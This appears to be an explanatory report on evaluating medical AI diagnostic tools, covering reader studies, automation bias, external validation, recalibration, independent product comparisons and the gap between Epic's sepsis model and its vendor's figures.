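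With more readers, a smaller gain can be statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes an experiment by Steiner and colleagues in which six pathologists judged 70 lymph-node slides. Their sensitivity for very small metastases was 83% without the tool and 91% with it (p = 0.02).

The software's maker, Paige, designed the three-reader study. Paige's web page and the paper's abstract both report the 19-point gain of the two pathologists who improved, but not the 12-point average for all three. The evidence on speed is stronger, since all three pathologists worked faster and the average time per slide fell from 129 seconds to 58.

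### A reader study behind an FDA authorisation

In September 2021 the FDA authorised another Paige product, Paige Prostate, through the De Novo route. The software analyses digital slides of prostate biopsies and marks the spot most likely to contain cancer. *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary from the consultancy Innolitics, describes a sequential study in which 16 pathologists judged 527 slides, each from a different patient. Cancer was present in 171 slides, and in nearly half of those the tumour was no larger than half a millimetre.

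| | Without the software | With the software | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

This result is much more convincing than the lymph-node one because all 16 pathologists found more cancers with the software. The share of cancers they found rose by 0.6 to 24.0 percentage points. The two who had found less than 75% without the software improved most, and without those two, the average gain would be 5.3 points. The two specialists gained an average of 2.9 points, and the 14 generalists gained an average of 8.0.

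The study counted a request for more information, such as an extra stain or a second opinion, as a positive result. With the software, the average pathologist changed a wrong "no cancer" reading on about 13 slides, about 11 of them to a request for more information and fewer than three to a diagnosis of cancer.

Pathologists ordinarily order extra stains when in doubt, but the study did not allow this. Patients also often have 12 to 14 samples taken, so a cancer that the pathologist misses on one slide may be visible on another. According to the decision summary, the benefit per patient is therefore expected to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%. When announcing the authorisation, the FDA also pointed out that the study had not evaluated the tool's effect on patients' final diagnoses.

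### A larger study and some conflicting results

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover study of 61 readers from 17 countries. The software combined the five best algorithms from an international research competition. The researchers divided 360 scans into six sets of 60, and each reader judged one set with and without the software, with a four-week washout between the two readings. The researchers calculated in advance how many readers and scans they needed and used the Obuchowski–Rockette method. Nancy Obuchowski was a co-author.

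| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| Sensitivity | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 46.7% | 50.1% |

All three gains were statistically significant but modest. The rise in sensitivity is equivalent to finding about three more of the 122 cancers. Less experienced readers gained more than experts (0.053 against 0.018 in AUROC). The software alone scored 0.947, higher than the readers who used it, presumably because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Only 74 of the scans came from a hospital that was new to the software, so the study is weaker evidence of how it would perform at other hospitals.

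Other studies of prostate MRI have been less favourable. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial Siemens product with six readers and 100 consecutive patients. The readers' AUROC was 0.86 without the product and 0.87 with it, not a significant difference. The study was too small to rule out a gain like the one Twilt and colleagues found.

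Its sequential design may also have mattered. Readers changed only 35 of their 600 suspicion scores after seeing the software's output, perhaps because they had just committed to an answer. In the crossover study, a third of the scores differed between sessions, although some would have changed after a month anyway.

In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI*, the software made readers more cautious about calling a scan positive. Specificity rose from 59.7% to 67.8%, but sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 84.5%, and readers missed an average of 8.2 of 53 cancers instead of 5.2. The change was significant among less experienced readers but not among experts. Overall accuracy rose slightly despite the extra missed cancers.

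### Why results may not carry over to the clinic

Clinicians may perform differently in an experiment than they do at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Gur and colleagues tested this in *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008) by having nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already interpreted in practice. The radiologists were more accurate in the clinic, and their results there varied less from one radiologist to another. A reader study may therefore underestimate clinicians' accuracy without the tool, which leaves more room for the tool to improve it.

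Evans and colleagues found a difference in the other direction in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They slipped mammograms with known cancers into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. In a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, radiologists missed 12%. People who expect to find disease may search harder or flag more doubtful cases. Because the two experiments found differences in opposite directions, no standard correction can convert a laboratory result into a clinical one.

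The choice of cases can also inflate the benefit. Suppose a tool raises sensitivity by 12 percentage points for tiny tumours and two for larger ones. If half the tumours in the test set are tiny, the average gain is seven points, but in a clinic where one in ten is tiny, it is three. Readers in a study often lack the patient's history and earlier scans, which might have led them to the right answer without the tool. They also usually have time to consider each flag because no patients are waiting.

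The lymph-node task allows a rough comparison between reader studies and clinical practice. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* reports a non-randomized trial at a single centre, where sensitivity was 60% with AI and 55.8% without it. The three-reader study found 93.2% and 81.2%, but the patients and methods differed, so the laboratory setting may explain little of the gap. As in the laboratory, pathologists worked faster with AI, spending 3 minutes 41 seconds on the slides instead of 6 minutes 4 seconds, though this comes from only 27 measurements of two people.

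### The history of computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection for mammography is the best-known case of a tool that did well in experiments but disappointed in practice. The software, developed from the 1980s, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In a reader study reported by Chan and colleagues in 1990, 15 radiologists detected small clusters of calcium, a possible sign of cancer, significantly better with the computer's marks. The FDA approved the first commercial system in 1998. Medicare later paid extra when radiologists used such software, and by 2008 they were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

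*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined the software's effect in practice, using about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during the study.

| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

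The changes in sensitivity and in cancers found were not statistically significant, but specificity fell significantly and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. This is partly because few women who are screened have cancer. If software puts two false marks on the average examination, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women must dismiss about 2,000 marks to find four or five cancers.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), by Lehman and colleagues, compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 that they had read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with the software. The study largely answered three objections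 that defenders of the software could raise to the earlier results: only seven facilities had adopted it, their radiologists were still learning to use it, and most of the images were on film.

Neither study assigned the software at random, so other differences between facilities or patients may have affected the results. The early systems were also far less accurate than modern AI, so their failure does not predict how modern AI will perform. But the early software was widely used for years before anyone had good evidence of its effect on screening.

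### Automation bias

One possible reason for lower sensitivity with a tool is automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer's advice. Investigators can measure this bias by deliberately giving readers wrong advice, which would be unethical when treating real patients.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

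| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm of wrong advice, because radiologists with no suggestion might have done worse than those with a correct one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment in radiography, made a fairer comparison by recording each participant's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.

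On those figures, a tool that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 12 points on balance. But students' accuracy on images that showed an abnormality fell by 3.4 points after AI feedback, and mistakes on those images could delay treatment.

Written advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared chatbot advice containing errors with error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and about 14 percentage points lower in the group given advice with errors. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of the errors.

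Clinicians vary in how readily they follow a computer's recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper cites an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement.

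An ordinary reader study may include too few wrong outputs to measure automation bias well. In a separate test, Paige Prostate missed or misplaced the cancer on 5.5% of cancerous slides. At that rate, it would have been wrong on about nine of the 171 cancerous slides in its reader study. Pathologists in that study changed a correct positive answer to "no cancer" on an average of fewer than one slide each. This result is reassuring, but they had all recorded their own opinion before seeing the tool's answer, which may have protected them, so a tool that shows its answer from the start needs its own test.

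Investigators could test the FDA's belief that automation bias grows under time pressure by giving readers the same wrong advice with and without a time limit and comparing how often they follow it.

### The case for reader studies

A reader study's main strength is isolating the tool's effect. The same people judge the same cases with and without the tool, so researchers running a well-run crossover study can attribute a difference to the tool more confidently than Fenton and colleagues could by comparing facilities.

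Reader studies are also much cheaper than trials. Where screening finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women, investigators running a trial would have to screen 20,000 to 25,000 women to collect 100 cancers, but for a reader study they can take 100 from an archive. MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled more than 100,000 women. Few companies could afford a trial of that size for every product or major update.

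An inexpensive experiment can also catch a poor design before it affects anyone's care. The prostate study in which sensitivity fell used AI reports on just 127 men, yet it showed that less experienced readers missed more cancers with the software. A developer could then change the threshold, or show the output only after the reader has given an opinion, and repeat the study on stored scans.

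## Tests at other hospitals and in other populations

Most hospitals that buy a diagnostic tool had no part in building or testing it, so they need to know whether it will be as accurate for their own patients. External validation is meant to show this, but many models never undergo it. Byeon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed 71 studies of models designed to detect an early decline in memory or thinking, and most of the studies used no outside data.

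### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can also develop at a single hospital over time.

A tool's accuracy can differ between hospitals because their patients differ. Photographs of the retina are harder to read in a clinic with many elderly people, because cataracts and small pupils make the pictures less clear. How common the disease is also varies, which changes the share of positive results that are correct and can make a model's predicted risks too high or too low.

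The equipment a clinic uses can change the input to diagnostic software. *Utilizing fundus images captured by two ultra-wide field imaging systems* compared two retinal cameras on the same 113 patients, and one camera's pictures led to higher severity grades than the other's. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* describes a test in Oslo of EyeArt, a commercial program for diabetic eye disease. The camera there took much wider pictures than EyeArt accepts, so the investigators cropped them. EyeArt also rejected both eyes if one was unreadable, so they uploaded the same eye twice. Their results therefore apply to EyeArt with these workarounds, which another clinic might not use.

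Changing equipment doesn't always affect a tool's performance. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* describes a system for detecting swelling at the centre of the retina that performed consistently on scanners from three manufacturers and on seven international datasets.

Models that use health records also depend on how staff treat patients and what they write down. Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, uses vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and diagnosis codes from the previous year. If a hospital orders fewer tests or records fewer diagnoses, the model has less information about patients who are just as ill. The reference standard can vary for the same reason. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a blood culture and other criteria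 were met. If a doctor never ordered a blood culture for a patient with sepsis, that patient would be counted as not having it, and a correct alert would be counted as false.

### What local recalibration can repair

A tool can do worse at a new hospital in several ways, and some are much easier to fix than others.

| Problem | Typical sign in the new hospital's data | Can local adjustment repair it? |
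|---|---|---|
| Loss of discrimination | The AUROC falls | No; the model needs retraining or better inputs |
| Loss of calibration | Predicted risks are too high or too low | Yes, by recalibrating the risks |
| Misplaced threshold | Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions while the AUROC holds | Yes, by moving the threshold |

LuAna, a Brazilian program for chest X-rays, appears to have had a threshold problem. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports LuAna's results on the developers' internal data and on 1,092 X-rays in an external test.

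| Finding | AUROC, internal and external | Sensitivity, internal and external | Specificity, internal and external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.77 and 0.81 | 88% and 55% | 49% and 87% |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.90 and 0.95 | 92% and 80% | 70% and 92% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.90 and 0.96 | 81% and 100% | 85% and 79% |

The program separated people with and without atelectasis slightly better than before, but it gave lower scores overall, so fewer people reached the fixed threshold. Sensitivity alone would therefore give the false impression that the program had become much worse at finding the condition. A lower threshold would recover much of the lost sensitivity but reduce specificity.

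If the only change is how common the disease is, a simple formula corrects the predicted risks:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease in the development data)

Suppose developers built a model at a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, and a second hospital uses it where 5% do. The odds of disease are 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.053 at the second. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a patient at the second hospital, the predicted odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Adjusting for the lower prevalence means multiplying these odds by 0.053 ÷ 0.25, which gives 0.09, or a risk of 8.3%. The unadjusted 30% would overestimate the patient's risk more than threefold. The formula assumes that sick patients are similar at both hospitals, as are well patients.

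When that assumption is doubtful, a hospital can fit a correction to its own patients' outcomes:

ln[p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the original risk and p′ the corrected one. The number a moves all the risks up or down, and a value of b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, so recalibration can't help a model that no longer ranks sick people above well ones. The hospital should check the corrected risks on patients it did not use to fit a and b, or they will look more accurate than they are.

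A model's AUROC can be lower at a new hospital even if the model still works properly. If the patients there are more alike, for instance because family doctors have already sent the obvious cases elsewhere, they are harder for any model or clinician to tell apart.

### How large the gap is in published reviews

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 imaging algorithms. Seventy performed worse on external data, 21 of them by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

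More recent reviews report mixed results. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies that used brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data to detect Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies had tested a model externally. Only ten of those gave comparable internal and external figures, and performance was lower in the external test in eight of them and higher in two.

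| Model based on | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity of the brain | 99.7% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
| Several types of data combined | 97.5% accuracy | 96.2% and 95.8% accuracy in two cohorts |
| Blood or other body fluids | AUROC 0.83 | AUROC 0.72 |
| Voice recordings | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.78 |

The largest fall in accuracy was 29 percentage points, in a model that used brain images. Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against using these ten studies to estimate the usual loss, because the studies are few, varied and self-selected. Part of a fall may also occur because the internal test gave too high a figure. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a demonstration that putting slices of the same person's brain scan in both the training and test sets raised measured accuracy by about 26 points.

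*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 33 studies of AI models that use scans to predict whether drugs or radiation have destroyed all of a patient's tumour before surgery. These predictions could help doctors decide who might avoid the operation.

| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
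| Datasets and patients | 27 datasets, 1,891 patients | 16 datasets, 777 patients |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average sensitivity | 77% | 73% |
| 95% prediction interval for sensitivity | 57% to 89% | 34% to 93% |
| Average specificity | 82% | 83% |
| 95% prediction interval for specificity | 60% to 93% | 36% to 98% |

The averages barely differ, but the prediction intervals are wide, so these models may not work equally well at every hospital. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about an average, whereas a prediction interval estimates the range within which the true figure would fall in a new, similar study. A hospital that adopted one of these models could plausibly find that it detected anywhere from a third of the complete responses to nearly all of them.

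Small samples may account for some of that width, since the external datasets averaged only 49 patients. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, because all but one of the 33 studies took place in China, and Li and colleagues counted patients from a later period as external even if they came from the same institution.

### Head-to-head tests of commercial products

Companies' accuracy figures are unreliable for comparing products because each company chooses its own patients and reference standard. In a head-to-head test, independent investigators run several products on the same patients. An early example was *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee and colleagues, 2021), which used photographs of nearly 24,000 US veterans. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers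 did not disclose which company's system had achieved which result, so buyers could not use the results to choose a product.

A much larger English study, published in 2025, named the companies. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 companies with potentially eligible products and gave them 15 months to submit software. Eight took part. The other 17 included Google and the makers of IDx-DR, the autonomous tool that the FDA authorised in 2018.

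The researchers ran the eight products on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. No company had used these images for training, and none could see the human grades. The reference standard was the screening programme's final human grade. Disease is "referable" if it is serious enough to send the patient to a hospital eye service.

| Product | Sensitivity for referable disease | Specificity | Visits flagged for human grading |
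|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 32.7% |

Some of these differences reflect the choice of threshold. NEC flagged almost everyone with referable disease but also most people without it, while MONA raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Thresholds can't explain all of the differences, because EyeArt had higher sensitivity and specificity than Eyecheckup AI, and Remidio had higher sensitivity and specificity than Retmarker.

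English screening requires human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and only Remidio met both standards. That comparison is harsh on the other systems, because the proposed use is to clear low-risk patients and leave the rest to human graders. A false alarm would then take up staff time rather than lead to a hospital visit. Many of the false alarms were also in patients who had mild disease that did not need referral. For proliferative disease, the most dangerous stage, all eight systems had a sensitivity between 95.8% and 99.5%, at least matching the 95.8% of the programme's first-line graders.

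The products also handled poor photographs differently. Human graders considered the pictures from about 5,600 visits unreadable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits for human attention, while MONA flagged only about 36%. MONA gave the rest a clear result, even though the graders could not tell whether the eyes were healthy.

Radiology has a similar scheme in the Netherlands, Project AIR. Its *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR* reports tests of nine of the 17 eligible products on X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals. Two products estimate children's bone age, and their typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years were no worse than the human readers' 0.68 years. The other seven detect lung nodules. Four of these did significantly better than human readers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 against the readers' average of 0.81, and three showed no clear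 difference from the readers.

So independent testing supported the case for several products, but the firms that took part may not be typical. Several companies with eligible products declined, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection*. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own study and suggest that some firms may have feared poor results.

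These tests also go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the organisers of Project AIR announced a second round of lung nodule tests for new products and updated versions (Besouw, 2024, *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*).

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools, A and B, on 1,707 X-rays without naming the companies. Tool A was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lung, and tool B was more specific. A difference in thresholds could produce that pattern even if the tools were equally good.

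The choice of reference standard may have affected the measured sensitivity more than the choice of tool did. CT scans of these patients showed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 55% of them on the X-rays, and the study measured sensitivity on those alone. A tool that found 90% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 90% by this standard, but about 50% if every abnormality on CT counted.

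### Differences between groups of patients

A tool's average accuracy can hide poor results in a particular group. Such groups could be detected in the London study because its population was unusually diverse: 39% of visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. For the more severe stages of disease, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, including men and women. Sensitivity varied more for mild disease affecting the centre of the retina, which made up most of the referable cases.

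| Product and group | Sensitivity for referable disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DRISTi, White patients | 91.0% | 45.6% |
| DRISTi, Black patients | 83.9% | 62.2% |
| MONA, patients under 30 | 90.2% | 85.6% |
| MONA, patients 75 or older | 76.2% | 83.1% |

DRISTi missed more disease in Black patients but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that it gave them lower scores and that the common threshold was too high for them. MONA missed more disease and raised more false alarms in the oldest patients than in the youngest, so no change of threshold would make it as accurate for the oldest. Poor image quality is a likely cause, because human graders also missed more in older people. Differences in disease severity between groups may explain part of either gap.

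Rudnicka and colleagues describe performance as equitable across groups. That description fits the severe stages, where a missed case does the most harm, but it fits referable disease as a whole less well.

Smaller studies can easily miss such gaps. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that sex, race and age had no significant effect on the accuracy of AEYE-DS, another eye-screening product. Its first study found a sensitivity of 93%. Judging from the confidence interval and prevalence, only about 57 participants had the disease, which is too few to rule out a large difference between men and women.

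Skin tone poses a similar problem for tools that analyze skin photographs. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested three models on 656 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. All three were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on the diverse images closed the gap, which adjusting a decision threshold could not have done.

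A tool can also keep its accuracy in a much poorer country. *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy in Africa* (Bellemo and colleagues, 2019) reports how a system trained on data from Singapore's screening programme performed on 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia. Its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity was 89%. A clinic with an older camera or less experienced photographers might get worse results, because accuracy also depends on image quality.

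### Sepsis Watch at community hospitals

Duke's sepsis model, unlike Epic's widely used one, did well in an external test. Its developers had trained it on 2014 and 2015 records from Duke's university hospital. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) covers 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. In Duke's own tests, it had ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the patients. The model also performed similarly for Black and White patients.

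But a high AUROC did not guarantee useful alerts at every site. An earlier version of the paper reports each department's sensitivity with the threshold set so that one alert in five is correct.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity with a PPV of 20% | PPV with a sensitivity of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |
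| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |

Green had the best AUROC but by far the lowest sensitivity at that setting. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so the threshold had to be very high to keep one alert in five correct. The last column suggests a better threshold for Green if staff accept that about one alert in six is correct. The model would then catch 60% of sepsis cases instead of 27%. Using a single threshold for all four departments would not have shown this option.

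The evidence is limited because the study was retrospective, its authors included people from the Duke institute that developed the model, and both health systems are in the eastern half of the United States. At the 60% setting, the alerts came an average of 3.4 to 4.9 hours before patients met the definition of sepsis, but no clinician saw them, so the study can't show whether anyone would have received treatment sooner.

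### How a hospital can test a tool on its own patients

Klontzas and colleagues recommend that radiology departments test even CE-marked tools on local data that reflect their scanning methods and patients. The hospital first decides which product version and threshold to test and what result it would accept. It then collects recent consecutive patients, including those with poor images, and has clinicians establish the diagnosis without seeing the tool's output. Finally, it calculates sensitivity, specificity, the share of the tool's flags that were correct and the share of cases the tool could not process.

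*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a careful test of this kind. The investigators ran an unchanged commercial product, at its maker's threshold, on chest X-rays from consecutive patients at one hospital who also had a CT scan within four hours. They compared it with an emergency physician who did not know the CT results. The hospital already used the tool, so its flags may have influenced who got a CT. Testing before the tool goes live avoids this weakness.

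Establishing the diagnoses takes the most work. A hospital can reduce this work by using existing radiology reports. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* describes a test of ChestEye, a commercial product, at a public hospital in São Paulo, where investigators used language models and text-matching rules to extract the findings from the reports. But if the tool finds something the radiologist overlooked, the test counts that finding as an error.

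The number of cases depends mainly on how many sick patients the hospital needs. For a sensitivity p and a margin of error w, a common approximation is

number of sick patients = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

A hospital needs about 140 sick patients to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. If a company claims 90% and the hospital measures 80% in 140 sick patients, the confidence interval runs from 73% to 86%, which is good evidence that the tool falls short locally. With only 30 sick patients, the interval would run from 63% to 90%, and the hospital could not tell whether the tool falls short.

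| Share of patients with the condition | Consecutive patients needed to find 140 with it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 700 |
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 3% | About 4,700 |
| 1% | 14,000 |

For a rare condition, a hospital can instead test the tool on 140 known cases from its archive and a few hundred randomly chosen patients without the condition. It then has to calculate the PPV using the condition's real prevalence among its patients. This method saves a lot of work, but the archive contains only diagnosed cases, so the test can't measure how well the tool detects cases that everyone missed.

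Many hospitals lack the staff for even this much, as the Project AIR researchers pointed out in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*. Comparing accuracy between groups of patients takes far more data, because each group must include enough people with the disease. The London researchers calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to measure sensitivity for proliferative disease with similar precision in the three main ethnic groups, since only about 1% of visits involved that stage. Few hospitals could collect that much data alone, but a regional or national screening programme could run the test once and publish the results for every hospital it serves.

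## Independent tests of a widely used sepsis model against its vendor's figures

Independent teams have tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, so anyone can compare its vendor's claims with hospitals' measurements. The vendor is Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company whose electronic health records ran in 56% of US hospitals and health systems when Malcom wrote *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Like Duke's Sepsis Watch, the model runs in the background and is meant to identify patients who are about to develop sepsis. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

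Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### Regulatory status and the source of Epic's figures

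According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, version 1 did not need FDA review before hospitals started using it, and hospitals did not have to report its performance to any central body. Three 2026 studies of version 2 do not mention an FDA authorisation, although that does not prove it has none.

Software that sends urgent sepsis alerts now counts as a device and has its own category in the FDA's *Product Classification* database. Clinicians are not supposed to use it as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. At least two smaller companies have permission to sell such software. Prenosis, a Chicago company, was the first, with a score based on 22 measurements, MedTech Dive reported. Bayesian Health obtained clearance on April 30, 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

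Without an FDA summary, hospitals have depended on what Epic tells them. McKnight's Senior Living reported that researchers who tested version 1 complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". The figures for version 2 are not much easier to find. Wong and colleagues got theirs, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, from a video meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88 and add that it comes from the three health systems whose data Epic used to train the model, so neither range is evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

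### Version 1 and the dispute over who had sepsis

Epic's information sheet gave version 1 of its sepsis model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, reported 0.63. They had checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations against their own definition of sepsis. With the alert threshold at 6, the results were:

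| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because clinicians had already acted. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to help one patient whose treatment was late.

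Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures mainly to the definition of sepsis. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so every study needs a rule to decide who had it and when it began. Epic had counted the patients whom hospitals billed as sepsis cases and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. Singh objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss cases, and that Epic's model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised. Singh nevertheless told Malcom that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis".

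This explanation has some outside support. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which Cull and colleagues also used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

Epic disputed the Michigan results, objecting that the researchers had picked a low threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than 67% of the cases and left the AUROC unchanged. Michigan's hospital used the threshold of 6 in practice, and Epic itself recommended a value between 5 and 8. *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*, from EHRIntelligence, describes a comparison with three simpler scores. At a high threshold, version 1 of Epic's model was more accurate than those scores, but it was less timely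 and missed more cases.

Sepsis may also have been harder to predict at Michigan. A later study of version 1 at nine hospitals found worse performance where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, as Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At the same alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan but only 4.9% of the 145,885 visits studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

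### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 used about 50 variables, including medication orders, an Epic executive told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. If that order raises the patient's score, the alert may give the doctor no new information, but a test that credits every alert before the official onset of sepsis will still count it as a successful prediction. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

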